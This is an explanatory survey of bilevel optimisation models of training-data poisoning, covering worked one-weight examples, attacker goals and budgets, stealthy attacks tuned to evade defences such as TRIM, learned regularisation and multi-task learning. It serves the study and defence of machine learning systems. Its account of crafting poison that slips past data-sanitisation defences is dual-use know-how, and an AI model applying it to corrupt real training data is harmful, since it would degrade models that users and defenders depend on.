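# Bilevel optimisation models of attacks on machine learning: direct, indirect and hybrid attacks

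## The attacker, the learner and the two nested problems

Bilevel optimisation models of attacks on machine learning describe an attack as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing part of the training data, and the learner solves the inner problem by fitting a model to the resulting data. The attacker wants a bad model but can influence it only through the data, and so has to account for how training will respond to them. Researchers use these bilevel models mainly to estimate how much harm a limited amount of bad data could do and to test defences against it.

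Most of this work concerns one learner with one training set, but some concerns a system that learns several related tasks together. An attacker may then inject data into the tasks it wants to harm (a direct attack), only into other tasks (an indirect attack), or into both (a hybrid attack). The same two nested problems underlie all of these cases, and they are easiest to follow when the learner fits a single number.

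### Training, poisoning and evasion

Training a model means choosing values for its parameters, written w here. A loss function measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples for a given w. In supervised learning, where every example is labelled with the right answer, the training algorithm looks for the w with the smallest loss. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the training stage this way. For example, if a model has one feature x and predicts wx, its squared error on an example with label y is (wx − y)², and the training algorithm picks the w that minimises the sum of these errors over all the examples.

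Many learners minimise a loss, which measures error, plus a regularisation term, which penalises large parameters. A common example is λ‖w‖², where the positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is meant to keep the model from following a few odd examples too closely. It also matters a good deal for attacks, because adding this squared penalty to a convex loss gives the learner exactly one best answer to each data set. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. Adding the penalty makes the sum strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has exactly one lowest point. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) proves this, for any positive λ, for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting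 which of two classes an example belongs to.

An attacker can interfere with a machine learning system before or after training. Poisoning changes the training data, and so the learned model. Evasion changes the inputs to the trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled email. The attacker puts many words from legitimate mail into messages that will enter the training set as spam, and the trained filter then gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Rewording a spam message until the trained filter lets it through would be evasion. Backdoor attacks need both kinds of access, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input.

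The important mathematical difference between poisoning and evasion is whether the learner solves its problem again after the attacker acts. It does under poisoning, which creates the second optimisation problem. Under plain evasion, w stays fixed and the attacker simply searches over inputs. A learner that trains in anticipation of evasion also creates nested problems, but in that case the learner moves first. Models of poisoning usually assume that the attacker does not change the test inputs, so all the harm comes from the change in w. *Security evaluation* studies of the time stated this assumption explicitly. For example, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) assumes that the poisoning attacker has no influence on the test data.

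In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the data and the learning method, including the penalty, and can therefore work out in advance how the learner will respond to any injected data. Few real attackers know this much. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, gave their attacker the learner's training data and called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defended it because it yields a worst-case analysis, which is what a defender wants to know, and because an attacker without the real training data could collect a surrogate set from the same distribution and attack that. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, also conceded that full knowledge of the learning algorithm is a strong assumption, but defended it as a starting point for understanding optimal attacks.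 In their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that in most poisoning attacks without full knowledge, the attacker computes the bad data against a substitute model and then uses them against the real one. These weaker attacks therefore still use the white-box calculation, although the resulting data may do less damage to the real model than to the substitute.

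### The program in symbols

Write D for the clean data, the learner's legitimate training points, and P for the injected data, the points that the attacker adds. The learner trains on the two together, D ∪ P. Let L(D ∪ P, w) be the quantity that the learner minimises, usually a loss plus a penalty. Let U(w) be the harm that the attacker gets from a model with parameters w, for example its loss on clean data. The attacker's problem is then:

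maximise U(w*) over the permitted choices of P,

subject to: w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w) over w.

The attacker's and learner's problems form a bilevel program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must solve a second optimisation problem. The attacker's problem is the upper level and the learner's is the lower level. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the general form, in which each level can have further constraints of its own.

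Most of the difficulty comes from the second line. Without it, the attacker could choose w directly and would pick the most harmful model. The second line makes a pair (P, w) feasible only if the learner would arrive at w by training on D ∪ P, so the attacker has to search for the most harmful model among those that some permitted P would produce. P does not appear in U, so an injected point does harm only by changing w*.

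In the model of Costa and colleagues, the attacker adds a fixed number of points to the training set of a logistic regression. The labels of these points are set in advance, and the attacker chooses their features, each between 0 and 1. U is the logistic loss on the clean training data, and L is the logistic loss on all the data plus the penalty λ‖w‖². The penalty appears only at the lower level because it is part of the defender's training, not the attacker's objective. Cinà and colleagues give a more general version, in which the attacker perturbs a set of training points within permitted limits and measures harm on a separate set of clean validation examples. Many published attacks are special cases of this version, with different choices of U, the limits on P, or the learner.

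### Leader and follower

The structure is much older than machine learning. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces it to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a market with two firms, one of which could anticipate the other. Suppose both firms make the same good at the same cost per unit, and the price starts at 12 above that cost and falls by 1 with each unit either firm produces. If the firms decide as equals, each making its best reply to the other's output, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm, the leader, knows that when it produces q units, the other firm, the follower, will make its best reply of (12 − q)/2. Using this formula to maximise its own profit, the leader produces 6 units and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 units and earns 9. The leader earns more than before because it accounts for how its output determines the follower's,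 whereas the follower takes the leader's output as given.

Mathematicians and economists call a bilevel program a Stackelberg game. In a poisoning model the attacker leads and the learner follows. The word "game" may mislead a little, since the learner in these models runs its usual training procedure on contaminated data, with no information about the attack. Salas interprets a bilevel program as the leader's problem alone, with the lower level as the leader's model of how somebody else will react. This interpretation fits poisoning well, and under it a white-box attacker is one whose model of the learner is exactly right.

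The objectives of the two levels need not be opposed at all. In Stackelberg's market both firms would like a high price. At the other extreme lies the case in which they are exact opposites, so that the attacker's harm is the very quantity the learner minimises, U = L(D ∪ P, w*). The program then becomes

maximise over P the minimum over w of L(D ∪ P, w),

which is a min-max problem, and the game is zero-sum: whatever one side gains the other loses. It is tempting to think of all poisoning in this way, but the usual model is not quite of this kind. Cinà and colleagues describe the two objectives as conflicting, since the learner minimises a regularised loss and the attacker maximises a loss on data from the same distribution. Conflicting is weaker than opposite. The learner's objective includes the penalty and the errors on the injected points, and the attacker cares about neither. There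 can accordingly be choices of P that make the learner's own objective worse while the clean loss improves. Some researchers adopt the min-max form as a stand-in all the same. Costa and colleagues mention work by Steinhardt and others from 2017 that uses the minimised loss on the contaminated data as a surrogate for the harm, and they contrast it with their own model, which maximises the clean loss itself.

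### When the learner has several best replies

So far the learner's reply has been a single w*. If several values of w minimise L equally well, the program as written does not determine how much harm P does, because U may differ among them. For example, suppose a learner has two weights and no penalty, and the second feature is 0 in every training example, clean or injected. The data then determine the first weight but not the second, so a later input whose second feature is 1 could get almost any prediction.

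There are two standard ways to complete the definition. In the optimistic version, the follower picks whichever of its best replies suits the leader best, and in the pessimistic version, whichever suits the leader worst. The names reflect the leader's point of view, which is confusing in a security setting, where the leader is the attacker. The optimistic version of a poisoning model breaks ties in training in the attacker's favour, so it gives the larger estimate of harm, and a defender who wants a cautious figure should use it. Mei and Zhu's program is optimistic in this sense, because it optimises the attacker's objective jointly over the data and the learned model, subject to the model being one of the learner's minimisers.

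Whether the leader is optimistic or pessimistic can determine whether the problem has a solution. Salas gives an example in which the leader picks a number x to minimise |x| + y, while the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower's best reply is y = 0 when x is negative and y = 1 when x is positive. At x = 0, every y is a best reply. An optimistic leader chooses x = 0 and expects y = 0, so that |x| + y = 0. A pessimistic leader expects y = 1 at x = 0, which gives a total of 1, and so prefers a slightly negative x, which gives only |x|. But a negative x closer to zero is always better, so no choice is best. Pujara and Sinha note that the pessimistic version needs stronger assumptions to guarantee a solution, and that it is in effect a three-level problem, because one must also search the follower's best replies for the one that is worst for the leader.

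This difficulty does not arise if the learner has only one best reply, which is a good reason for theorists to favour regularised learners. With the penalty in place, the two-weight learner above would set its second weight to zero, and in general strong convexity makes the optimistic and pessimistic versions the same problem. The min-max problem also avoids the difficulty, because there U is the learner's own objective, which takes the same value at every minimiser.

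### One weight and one injected point

A case small enough to do by hand shows how the levels interact. The learner predicts wx from a single feature x, using a single weight w. The clean data consist of one point, (1, 1), with feature 1 and label 1. The attacker injects one point, (x, −1), whose label is fixed at −1 and whose feature x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The learner minimises squared error plus w²:

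L(D ∪ P, w) = (w − 1)² + (xw + 1)² + w².

Multiplied out, this is (2 + x²)w² − 2(1 − x)w + 2. For any fixed x it is a parabola in w that opens upwards, so the learner's problem is convex and has one solution,

w* = (1 − x)/(2 + x²).

The attacker measures harm by the loss on the clean point, U(w) = (w − 1)². With no injected point, the learner would minimise (w − 1)² + w² and choose w* = 1/2, giving a clean loss of 0.25. The loss is above zero because the penalty w² keeps the weight below 1, the value that would fit the clean point perfectly. The table gives the outcome and the minimum value of the learner's objective for several choices of x.

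| Injected feature x | Learned weight w* | Clean loss U(w*) | Minimum of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| −0.9 | 0.676 | 0.105 | 0.715 |
| −0.732 | 0.683 | 0.100 | 0.817 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.605 | 1.889 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The attacker's best choice is x = 1. The injected point (1, −1) has the same feature as the clean point but the opposite label, so the learner chooses w* = 0. The clean loss is then four times what it would have been without the attack. At x = 0 the injected point has no effect, because the model predicts 0 there whatever the weight. When x is negative, the attack helps the learner. For example, the point (−1, −1) lies on the same line through the origin as (1, 1), so it is further evidence for a weight of 1 and partly offsets the effect of the penalty.

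An attacker who could see the whole table would choose x = 1. Realistic problems have hundreds of features, so nobody can draw up the table, and the usual method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the harm fastest. If the ascent starts at x = −0.9, where the clean loss is 0.105, a step to the right lowers the loss and a step to the left raises it. The ascent therefore moves left and stops at the limit, x = −1, where the clean loss is 0.111. No small step from there would increase the harm further, but the learner is still better off than it would be with no attack.

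The point x = −1 is a local maximum. The clean loss is lowest at x = 1 − √3, about −0.732, and ascent ends at x = 1 if it starts to the right of that value and at x = −1 if it starts to the left. The starting points that lead to x = −1 make up about 13 per cent of the permitted interval, so with a few random starts the attacker would almost certainly reach x = 1 at least once. Experiments are needed to determine how much local maxima protect a defender in larger problems. Biggio and colleagues found that gradient ascent reliably reached good local maxima in their experiments, even though the surface was non-convex.

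The combined problem is non-convex even though the learner's problem is convex in w for a fixed x. The attacker moves x, so the feasible pairs (x, w) are the points on the curve w = (1 − x)/(2 + x²). A convex feasible set would contain the straight line between any two of its points. The pairs (−1, 2/3) and (1, 0) are both feasible, but their midpoint (0, 1/3) is not, because the learner's reply to x = 0 is 1/2. The same thing happens on a larger scale in the logistic regression of Costa and colleagues, where the injected features multiply the model's coefficients in the equation that the learner's solution must satisfy. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), a bilevel program is "intrinsically non-convex" even when its lower level is convex. Bilevel problems are also NP-hard in general, as Mei and Zhu point out, which means that no known method solves all of them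 efficiently. Methods that aim for the true maximum exist, but they need much more computation.

Local maxima also matter for the worst-case argument for white-box attacks, because that argument needs the worst case and gradient ascent may find a milder attack. A defender who ran the ascent from x = −0.9 would conclude that one injected point is harmless, when it can quadruple the clean loss. An attack found by a local method therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible harm.

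The last column of the table shows that the minimum of L grows steadily as x goes from −1 to 1. A min-max attacker at x = −0.9 would therefore move right and end at x = 1, while an attacker who targets clean loss would move left. Both have the same best choice in this example, but their first steps differ because the learner's total loss L includes its error on the injected point, which is small at x = −1 and large at x = 1.

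### From support vector machines to a general framework

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, credit Barreno and co-authors with introducing poisoning attacks. Work that treats these attacks as nested optimisation goes back to Biggio and colleagues, who in 2012 attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as they can. Their attacker adds one point with a fixed label and moves its features step by step to increase the loss on a validation set, subject to the condition that the classifier remains optimal for the training data. That condition is the lower-level problem, although they do not use the term. They tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images each time. In the runs they present, a single injected image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20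 per cent. The training sets were small and results varied considerably between runs, so the figures are better evidence that the attack works than of how strong it would be elsewhere.

In 2015, Mei and Zhu supplied the general framework, writing the attack explicitly as a bilevel problem with an upper level over the data and a lower level over the model. It covers any learner whose training is a suitably regular convex problem. They came to it from machine teaching, the study of how to design the best training set for a learner when one already knows what it should learn. An attacker choosing data for a learning algorithm solves the same mathematical problem as a teacher, but for a different purpose. In one of their examples, a hypothetical attacker wants to hide a warming trend in the yearly number of days on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000, and alters the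 recorded numbers until the fitted line no longer slopes downwards. Both papers depend on a learner whose problem has an exact solution. Goldblum and colleagues find this requirement throughout the early work on classical models, and neural networks do not meet it.

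## The attacker's goals and limits, and the learner's reply

Researchers have to specify the harm U, the permitted choices of P and the details of the learner's training before the general program describes a particular attack. The same learner can look fragile or robust depending on which harm they measure, how far the injected points may differ from ordinary data, and whether the learner can adjust its penalty in response.

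### What the attacker wants

Most poisoning models take U to be the loss on a set of untainted data. If the set is a representative sample, the attacker wants the model to do badly in general. Researchers call this an availability attack, because it denies ordinary users a working model. In an integrity attack, the set contains only a few chosen examples, and the attacker wants the model to get those wrong but work normally elsewhere. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write both as the same bilevel program with different data at the upper level. They study regression, in which the model predicts a number rather than a class.

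Harming only the chosen examples is hard in simple models. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that a linear model has few parameters, so an attack that shifts its prediction at one point also shifts its predictions at many others. They also distinguish attackers who want any large error from those who want a particular kind, such as predictions that are too high. Squared error suits only the first group, because it treats errors in both directions alike.

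An attacker may instead want the parameters to take a particular value, in which case the upper level minimises the distance between w* and that target. The attack on the Lake Mendota ice records had a goal close to this. In the one-weight example above, an attacker who wants w* = 0.3 would inject a point with x of about 0.361. An attacker who wants w* = −1 can get no closer than w* = 0, because no permitted x gives a negative weight. Since this kind of goal does not depend on accuracy, an attack can reach its target exactly without making the model's predictions worse.

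### Training loss and test error

Attackers who want a bad model usually want it to be bad on future data, so Jagielski and colleagues measure success by the rise in error on a test set. But an attacker needs some data on which to compute U in advance. Jagielski and colleagues tried using a separate validation set and using the clean part of the training set. Using the training set means the attacker doesn't have to collect extra data.

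An attack that maximises the clean training loss need not maximise test error, because the unpoisoned model has fitted the noise in its training sample. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = 0.6x, but the learner's only clean point is (1, 1), because a measurement error raised the label from 0.6 to 1. Without a regularisation penalty, the learner chooses w = 1. The attacker injects a point (1, y) with y between −0.6 and 1.8, and the learner replies with w* = (1 + y)/2, which lies between 0.2 and 1.4.

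The clean training loss is (w* − 1)². The attacker maximises it by choosing w* = 0.2, where it reaches 0.64. The squared error on a true test point at x = 1 is (w* − 0.6)², which is 0.16 at w* = 0.2, the same as before the attack. If the attacker had pushed the weight up to 1.4, the training loss would have been 0.16, but the test error would have quadrupled to 0.64.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a result that explains the example. In regression without a penalty, maximising the clean training loss is equivalent to maximising the mean squared difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models' predictions. The attack therefore pushes the model as far as it can from the clean fit, which is not the same as the truth, although the two nearly coincide when there is plenty of clean data. The gap is wider for an attack that maximises the learner's whole training loss, because that loss includes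 the error on the attacker's own points. In classification, loss also differs from error rate, since one badly misclassified example can add a great deal to the loss but counts as only one error.

A validation set avoids the bias towards the clean fit, but it is also a finite sample. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) attacked unregularised logistic regression using validation sets of different sizes. On two of their three image data sets, attacks computed with a larger validation set caused more test error, because the injected points overfitted the smaller sets. On the third, size made little difference.

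### What the attacker can change, and by how much

In classification, the usual model fixes the label of each injected point in advance and lets the attacker choose the features. In regression, the label is a continuous number, so the attacker can also adjust it in small steps. Jagielski and colleagues introduced attacks that optimise features and labels together. In one comparison, their attacks gave a mean squared error 6.83 times as high as that of an earlier classification attack adapted to regression, and 155.7 times as high as with no poisoning. In a case study on predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, their attack changed the dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93 per cent.

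Letting the attacker choose the label can also remove local maxima. In the one-weight example, with the label fixed at −1, gradient ascent from x = −0.9 got stuck at x = −1. If the attacker can also choose any label between −1 and 1, ascent from the same starting point ends at (−1, 1), because raising the label lowers the learned weight whenever x is negative. That point does as much harm as (1, −1), since the learned weight is again w* = 0 and the clean loss is 1.

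The harm also depends on whether the attacker adds points or alters existing ones. Altering 10 of 100 clean points should do somewhat more harm than adding 10 bad ones, because it leaves the learner with 90 clean points instead of 100. If the learner has several tasks, the model must also specify which tasks' data the attacker can reach, since this distinguishes direct, indirect and hybrid attacks.

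Without limits on P, the upper-level problem often has no solution. With x = 1 in the one-weight example and a free label y, the learned weight is (1 + y)/3, so a single point could do any amount of harm if its label were extreme enough. The simplest limit is a box, which gives each feature or label a lowest and a highest value. Jagielski and colleagues scale all their data to between 0 and 1 and confine the injected points to the same range. A box can also fix a feature by setting both its limits to the original value.

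A norm ball limits the distance between an altered example and the original, and the choice of distance determines what kind of change works best for the attacker. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains this for images. If the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, or to the ordinary straight-line distance, the attacker does best by changing all the pixels slightly. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes leads to large changes in a few pixels. Some applications need other constraints. Altered malware, for instance, must still run.

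Finally, the budget limits the number of bad points. Researchers state it as a percentage of either the clean data or the final training set, and the two are easy to confuse. If the attacker adds 25 points to 100 clean ones, the budget is 25 per cent of the clean data but 20 per cent of the final training set. Jagielski and colleagues note that few researchers go above 20 per cent of the training set, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a small share of, for example, the workers on a crowdsourcing site. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) disagree, because many industrial sensors come from a few suppliers and have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise many more with little extra effort. They test budgets of up to 45 per cent.

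### Damage and the risk of detection

Box constraints and budgets limit what the attacker can do, but they don't account for whether a defender would notice the attack. An attacker who only maximises damage tends to produce points that look unlike the clean data. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, describe searching for such points as one of the core approaches to defence.

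Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, a defence for linear regression in which the defender knows that the training set has n clean points and p injected ones, but not which are which. TRIM first fits a model to n points chosen at random. It then finds the n points with the smallest errors under that model, refits the model to them, and repeats these two steps until the loss stops changing. In their experiments, the resulting models had errors within 1 per cent of those of models trained on clean data.

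TRIM also has a proven guarantee. Let r = p/n be the budget, with r below 1. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, then there is a fraction 1 − r of the clean points on which the model's mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − r) times the training loss the learner would have had without the attack. For a budget of 25 per cent, the error on those three quarters of the clean points is at most a third higher than that loss. A strength of the guarantee is that it makes no assumption about the injected points, but it doesn't cover the remaining fraction r of the clean data. It also applies only to the best subset, and the algorithm may stop at a local minimum.

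In practice, the larger problem is that the defender doesn't know the poisoned share, p. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, ran TRIM with several estimates of p and found that its success depended heavily on an accurate estimate. TRIM kept poisoned points when the estimate was too low, and discarded clean points and the information in them when it was too high. Test error rose in both cases.

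Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) put the attacker's concern about detection into the upper level. Let R be the attacker's own estimate of the risk that a defender will identify the injected points. Their attacker solves

maximise αU(w*) − (1 − α)R over the permitted choices of P,

subject to: w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w) over w.

U is the loss on validation data, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attacker gives to damage. At α = 1 this is the ordinary attack problem, and as α falls the attacker accepts less damage in return for a lower risk of detection. The two terms need a common scale, or one will dominate and α will have little effect. Detection is a penalty in the model rather than a strict limit, because the attacker does not know which defence the learner uses and so cannot know exactly which points it would reject.

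They tested the model on four data sets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended linear model, but the existing defences, including TRIM, worked poorly against them. At α = 0.1, where stealth dominates the attacker's objective, most defences gave a higher test error than no defence. Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only when the injected points made up less than about 15 per cent of the data.

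The experiment's defence settings may partly explain this result. Because the attacks went up to 45 per cent, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues configured the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40 per cent of all points. If only 10 per cent of a training set of 1,000 is bad, such a defence discards at least 300 clean points, and the findings of Müller and co-authors suggest that this alone would raise the error. The stealthiest attacks also do the least harm, so defending against them brings little benefit and can easily make the error worse. The experiments show that these defences can fail badly when the defender misjudges the size of the attack, which is realistic, but they are weaker evidence about a defender with a good estimate.

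Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need an estimate of the poisoned share. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which computes a probability distribution over weights instead of a single best value for each, and so gives every prediction a variance. This variance combines the noise in the data with the remaining uncertainty about the weights. If the noise level were known, more data could only reduce the variance. But BayesClean estimates the noise from the training set, and injected points that do not follow the clean pattern raise the estimate. The band of acceptable values around each prediction therefore widens as poisoning increases. BayesClean accepts points near the prediction, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the two limits were 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, and BayesClean also rejected the flagged points.

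At low levels of poisoning, BayesClean did about as well as other defences. When more than 20 to 30 per cent of the points were poisoned, it beat most of them, including against stealthy attacks. In a synthetic example, TRIM was given the exact number of injected points but began to miss some at around 24 per cent, while BayesClean still removed them at 30 per cent. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that this much poisoning pulls the fitted model towards the poisoned points until the clean points have the larger errors. DUTI also did well on most of the data, but it had the advantage of a small trusted data set.

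With BayesClean, the defender no longer has to guess the poisoned share but does have to choose the width of the band. Half a standard deviation is narrow, since only about 38 per cent of normally distributed errors fall within that distance of the mean, and a rule that kept only those points would discard most of a clean data set. The defence sometimes made neural networks worse, perhaps because it is built on linear regression. The attacks were not designed to counter BayesClean, so the results do not show how it would perform against attacks that were.

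### A learner that chooses its own penalty

So far the penalty λ has been a constant. Real learners usually choose it by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. Changing the data may change that choice, so an analysis with a fixed λ leaves out part of the learner's reply.

In a small example, the learner has one clean point, (1, 1), and chooses the weight w that minimises squared error plus λw². The attacker injects the point (1, −3), which changes the learned weight from 1/(1 + λ) to −2/(2 + λ). The table gives the loss on the clean point.

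| Penalty λ | Clean loss without attack | Clean loss with attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1.44 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

A learner who sets λ on clean data will choose 0. If an analyst then keeps λ at 0 and adds the injected point, the loss is 4, which makes the learner look very fragile. But a learner who knows that the clean point is trustworthy, and uses it to choose λ after the attack, will pick a very large λ and keep the loss close to 1. With λ fixed at 98, the attack hardly changes anything, but this is also misleading because the model was already almost useless.

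Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, included the learner's choice of λ in the bilevel program. The learner chooses λ to minimise the loss on a small trusted validation set. In the worst case, the attacker knows this set and chooses P to maximise the same loss. The upper level is then a min-max problem over λ and P, while the lower level still fits w. They solved it approximately, using gradient ascent on the injected points and gradient descent on λ. They computed the gradients with reverse-mode differentiation, which works backwards through the steps of training.

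The 2020 experiments used pairs of classes from three image datasets: the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and dogs and fish from ImageNet. Each training set had 512 images, of which the attacker controlled up to 85. On ImageNet, a neural network with a weak fixed penalty reached a test error of 12 per cent when the attacker controlled 16.6 per cent of the training data. With a strong fixed penalty, the error stayed nearly flat under attack, but without an attack it was higher than with the weak penalty. With a learned penalty, the error rose moderately and levelled off once the attacker controlled about 10 per cent of the data. Without an attack, the learned penalty gave a lower error than either fixed penalty.

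The 2023 study repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 5,000 training images per task and up to 1,750 of them poisoned. It replaced the ImageNet task with one using aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and replaced T-shirts with trousers. It also added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) to the usual squared penalty (L2). Both kinds helped about equally when the learner chose their strength on trusted data. The chosen strength grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off. The benefit was larger for neural networks than for logistic regression.

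These results revise an earlier finding by Xiao and co-authors, who attacked regularised linear classifiers while holding the penalty constant and found all of them very vulnerable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the effect by choosing the penalty through cross-validation on clean data and then keeping it fixed, and they call the resulting picture "overly pessimistic". The same objection applies to some extent to their own 2026 regression study, where they set the penalty to zero throughout because clean data favoured a value close to zero. A learner with trusted data might have done better than those experiments suggest.

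The protection depends on the trusted set. Ordinary cross-validation splits the training data, so every split may contain poison, which lets the attacker influence the choice of λ too. A larger trusted set does not always help, because the worst-case attacker also uses it to compute the attack. In the 2023 experiments with a learned penalty, smaller validation sets gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while larger ones gave lower test error on CIFAR-10. All the tasks had two classes and used small networks (fewer than 270,000 parameters), so the results may not apply to larger models.

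### An attacker who knows everything

Nearly all of these models assume a white-box attacker, and some also let the attacker see the learner's trusted set. The usual justification is that this gives a worst case, since a learner that withstands an attacker with full information should withstand one with less. Demontis and colleagues describe white-box results as empirical upper bounds on the damage.

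Real attackers may know less than this, so the figures could overstate the risk. One can measure by how much by giving the attacker less information. In the black-box setting of Demontis and colleagues, the attacker knows what the features are but not the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the model. The attacker must therefore compute the bad points against a surrogate model trained on similar data.

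A first-order approximation shows when those points will also harm the real target. Suppose the attacker can move a point by a small distance ε. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the point, and θ the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. A white-box attacker moves the point along g and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. A black-box attacker moves it along the surrogate's gradient and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖cos θ, which is half the white-box increase at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. For poisoning, the gradients must include the effect of retraining.

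Demontis and colleagues derive the same two factors, the size of the target's gradients and their alignment with the surrogate's, and add a third, how much the surrogate's loss varies with the data used to train it. They tested evasion and poisoning on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers from logistic regression to neural networks. They report that the experiments confirmed the analysis. Stronger regularisation tended to shrink the target's gradients and made the target harder to attack, which fits the results on learned penalties. Simpler models usually made better surrogates, because their smoother loss makes good local maxima easier to find.

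The finding about simple surrogates also weakens the claim that white-box results are upper bounds. A full-knowledge attacker who searches the loss of a complicated model can get stuck at one of its many local maxima, so an attacker with a simple surrogate could in principle find a more harmful point. White-box figures may therefore overestimate what real attackers achieve and still underestimate the worst case.

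Evidence also suggests that an attacker with limited information can still do much of the harm. Jagielski and colleagues tested a statistical attack that needs only estimates of the training data's mean and covariance, and query access to the model. It was much faster than their optimised attacks and only slightly less effective. In the 2026 regression study, several defences failed even though the attacker did not know which defence the learner used.

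It is therefore more reasonable to assume that the attacker has full knowledge when comparing defences than when predicting losses. A defence that fails against a white-box attack has a weakness, but the failure does not show how likely it is that anyone could exploit it. Estimating that also requires knowing what data an attacker could collect, how many training points they could control, and whether the learner checks its data before training.

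## Direct, indirect and hybrid attacks defined

In the attack models so far, the learner has one task, and the attacker puts bad data into that task's training set. When a learner fits several related models together, data injected into one task can change the model for another, so an attacker may be able to harm a task whose data it cannot reach.

### Learning several tasks together

Multi-task learning fits models for several related problems at once, so that each model can benefit from the other problems' data. *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Yeung, 2012) describes a version called multi-task relationship learning that also estimates how the tasks are related.

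Suppose there are m tasks. Task i has its own clean data Dᵢ, with nᵢ examples, and its own weight vector wᵢ. The matrix W has these vectors as its columns, and W′ is W with rows and columns swapped. The task relationship matrix Ω has one row and one column per task, and its entries work like covariances. A positive entry means that two tasks tend to have similar weights, a negative entry means that their weights tend to be opposite, and an entry near zero means that the tasks are unrelated. Write ℓ(Dᵢ, wᵢ) for the total prediction loss of wᵢ on Dᵢ, without any penalty. In the form that Zhao, An and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, adopt, the learner's problem is:

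minimise over W and Ω: Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) ℓ(Dᵢ, wᵢ) + (λ₁/2) tr(WW′) + (λ₂/2) tr(WΩ⁻¹W′),

subject to: Ω is positive semidefinite and tr(Ω) = 1.

The first term adds up the average loss of each task. Dividing by nᵢ stops a task with a lot of data from dominating the rest. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and tr(WW′) is the sum of all the squared weights, so the second term is the usual penalty on large weights. The third term links the tasks. The first constraint makes Ω a valid covariance matrix, and the second limits its size. Without that limit, the learner could make the third term vanish by making Ω very large, which would shrink Ω⁻¹.

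An example with two tasks, each with one weight, illustrates the third term. Let Ω have 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, so that the correlation between the tasks is 0.5, and let λ₂ be 0.75. The third term is then w₁² − w₁w₂ + w₂². It adds 1 to the learner's objective if both weights are 1, but 3 if one is 1 and the other is −1. With a correlation of −0.5 these two values are swapped, and with no correlation both are 1.5.

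The learner does not know Ω beforehand. Zhang and Yeung start from the assumption that all the tasks are unrelated, fit the weights, update Ω from the weights with an exact formula, and repeat. Substituting their formula into the third term gives a simple result for two tasks:

(λ₂/2)(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + 2‖w₁‖‖w₂‖|sin θ|),

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The extra cost disappears when the vectors lie along the same line, whether they point the same way or opposite ways. A strong negative relationship is therefore just as useful to the learner as a strong positive one. On data from a robot arm, where each of seven tasks is to predict the torque at one joint, Zhang and Yeung found a correlation of −0.98 between the second and third tasks. Learning the tasks together cut the normalised squared error on the second from 0.236 to 0.023.

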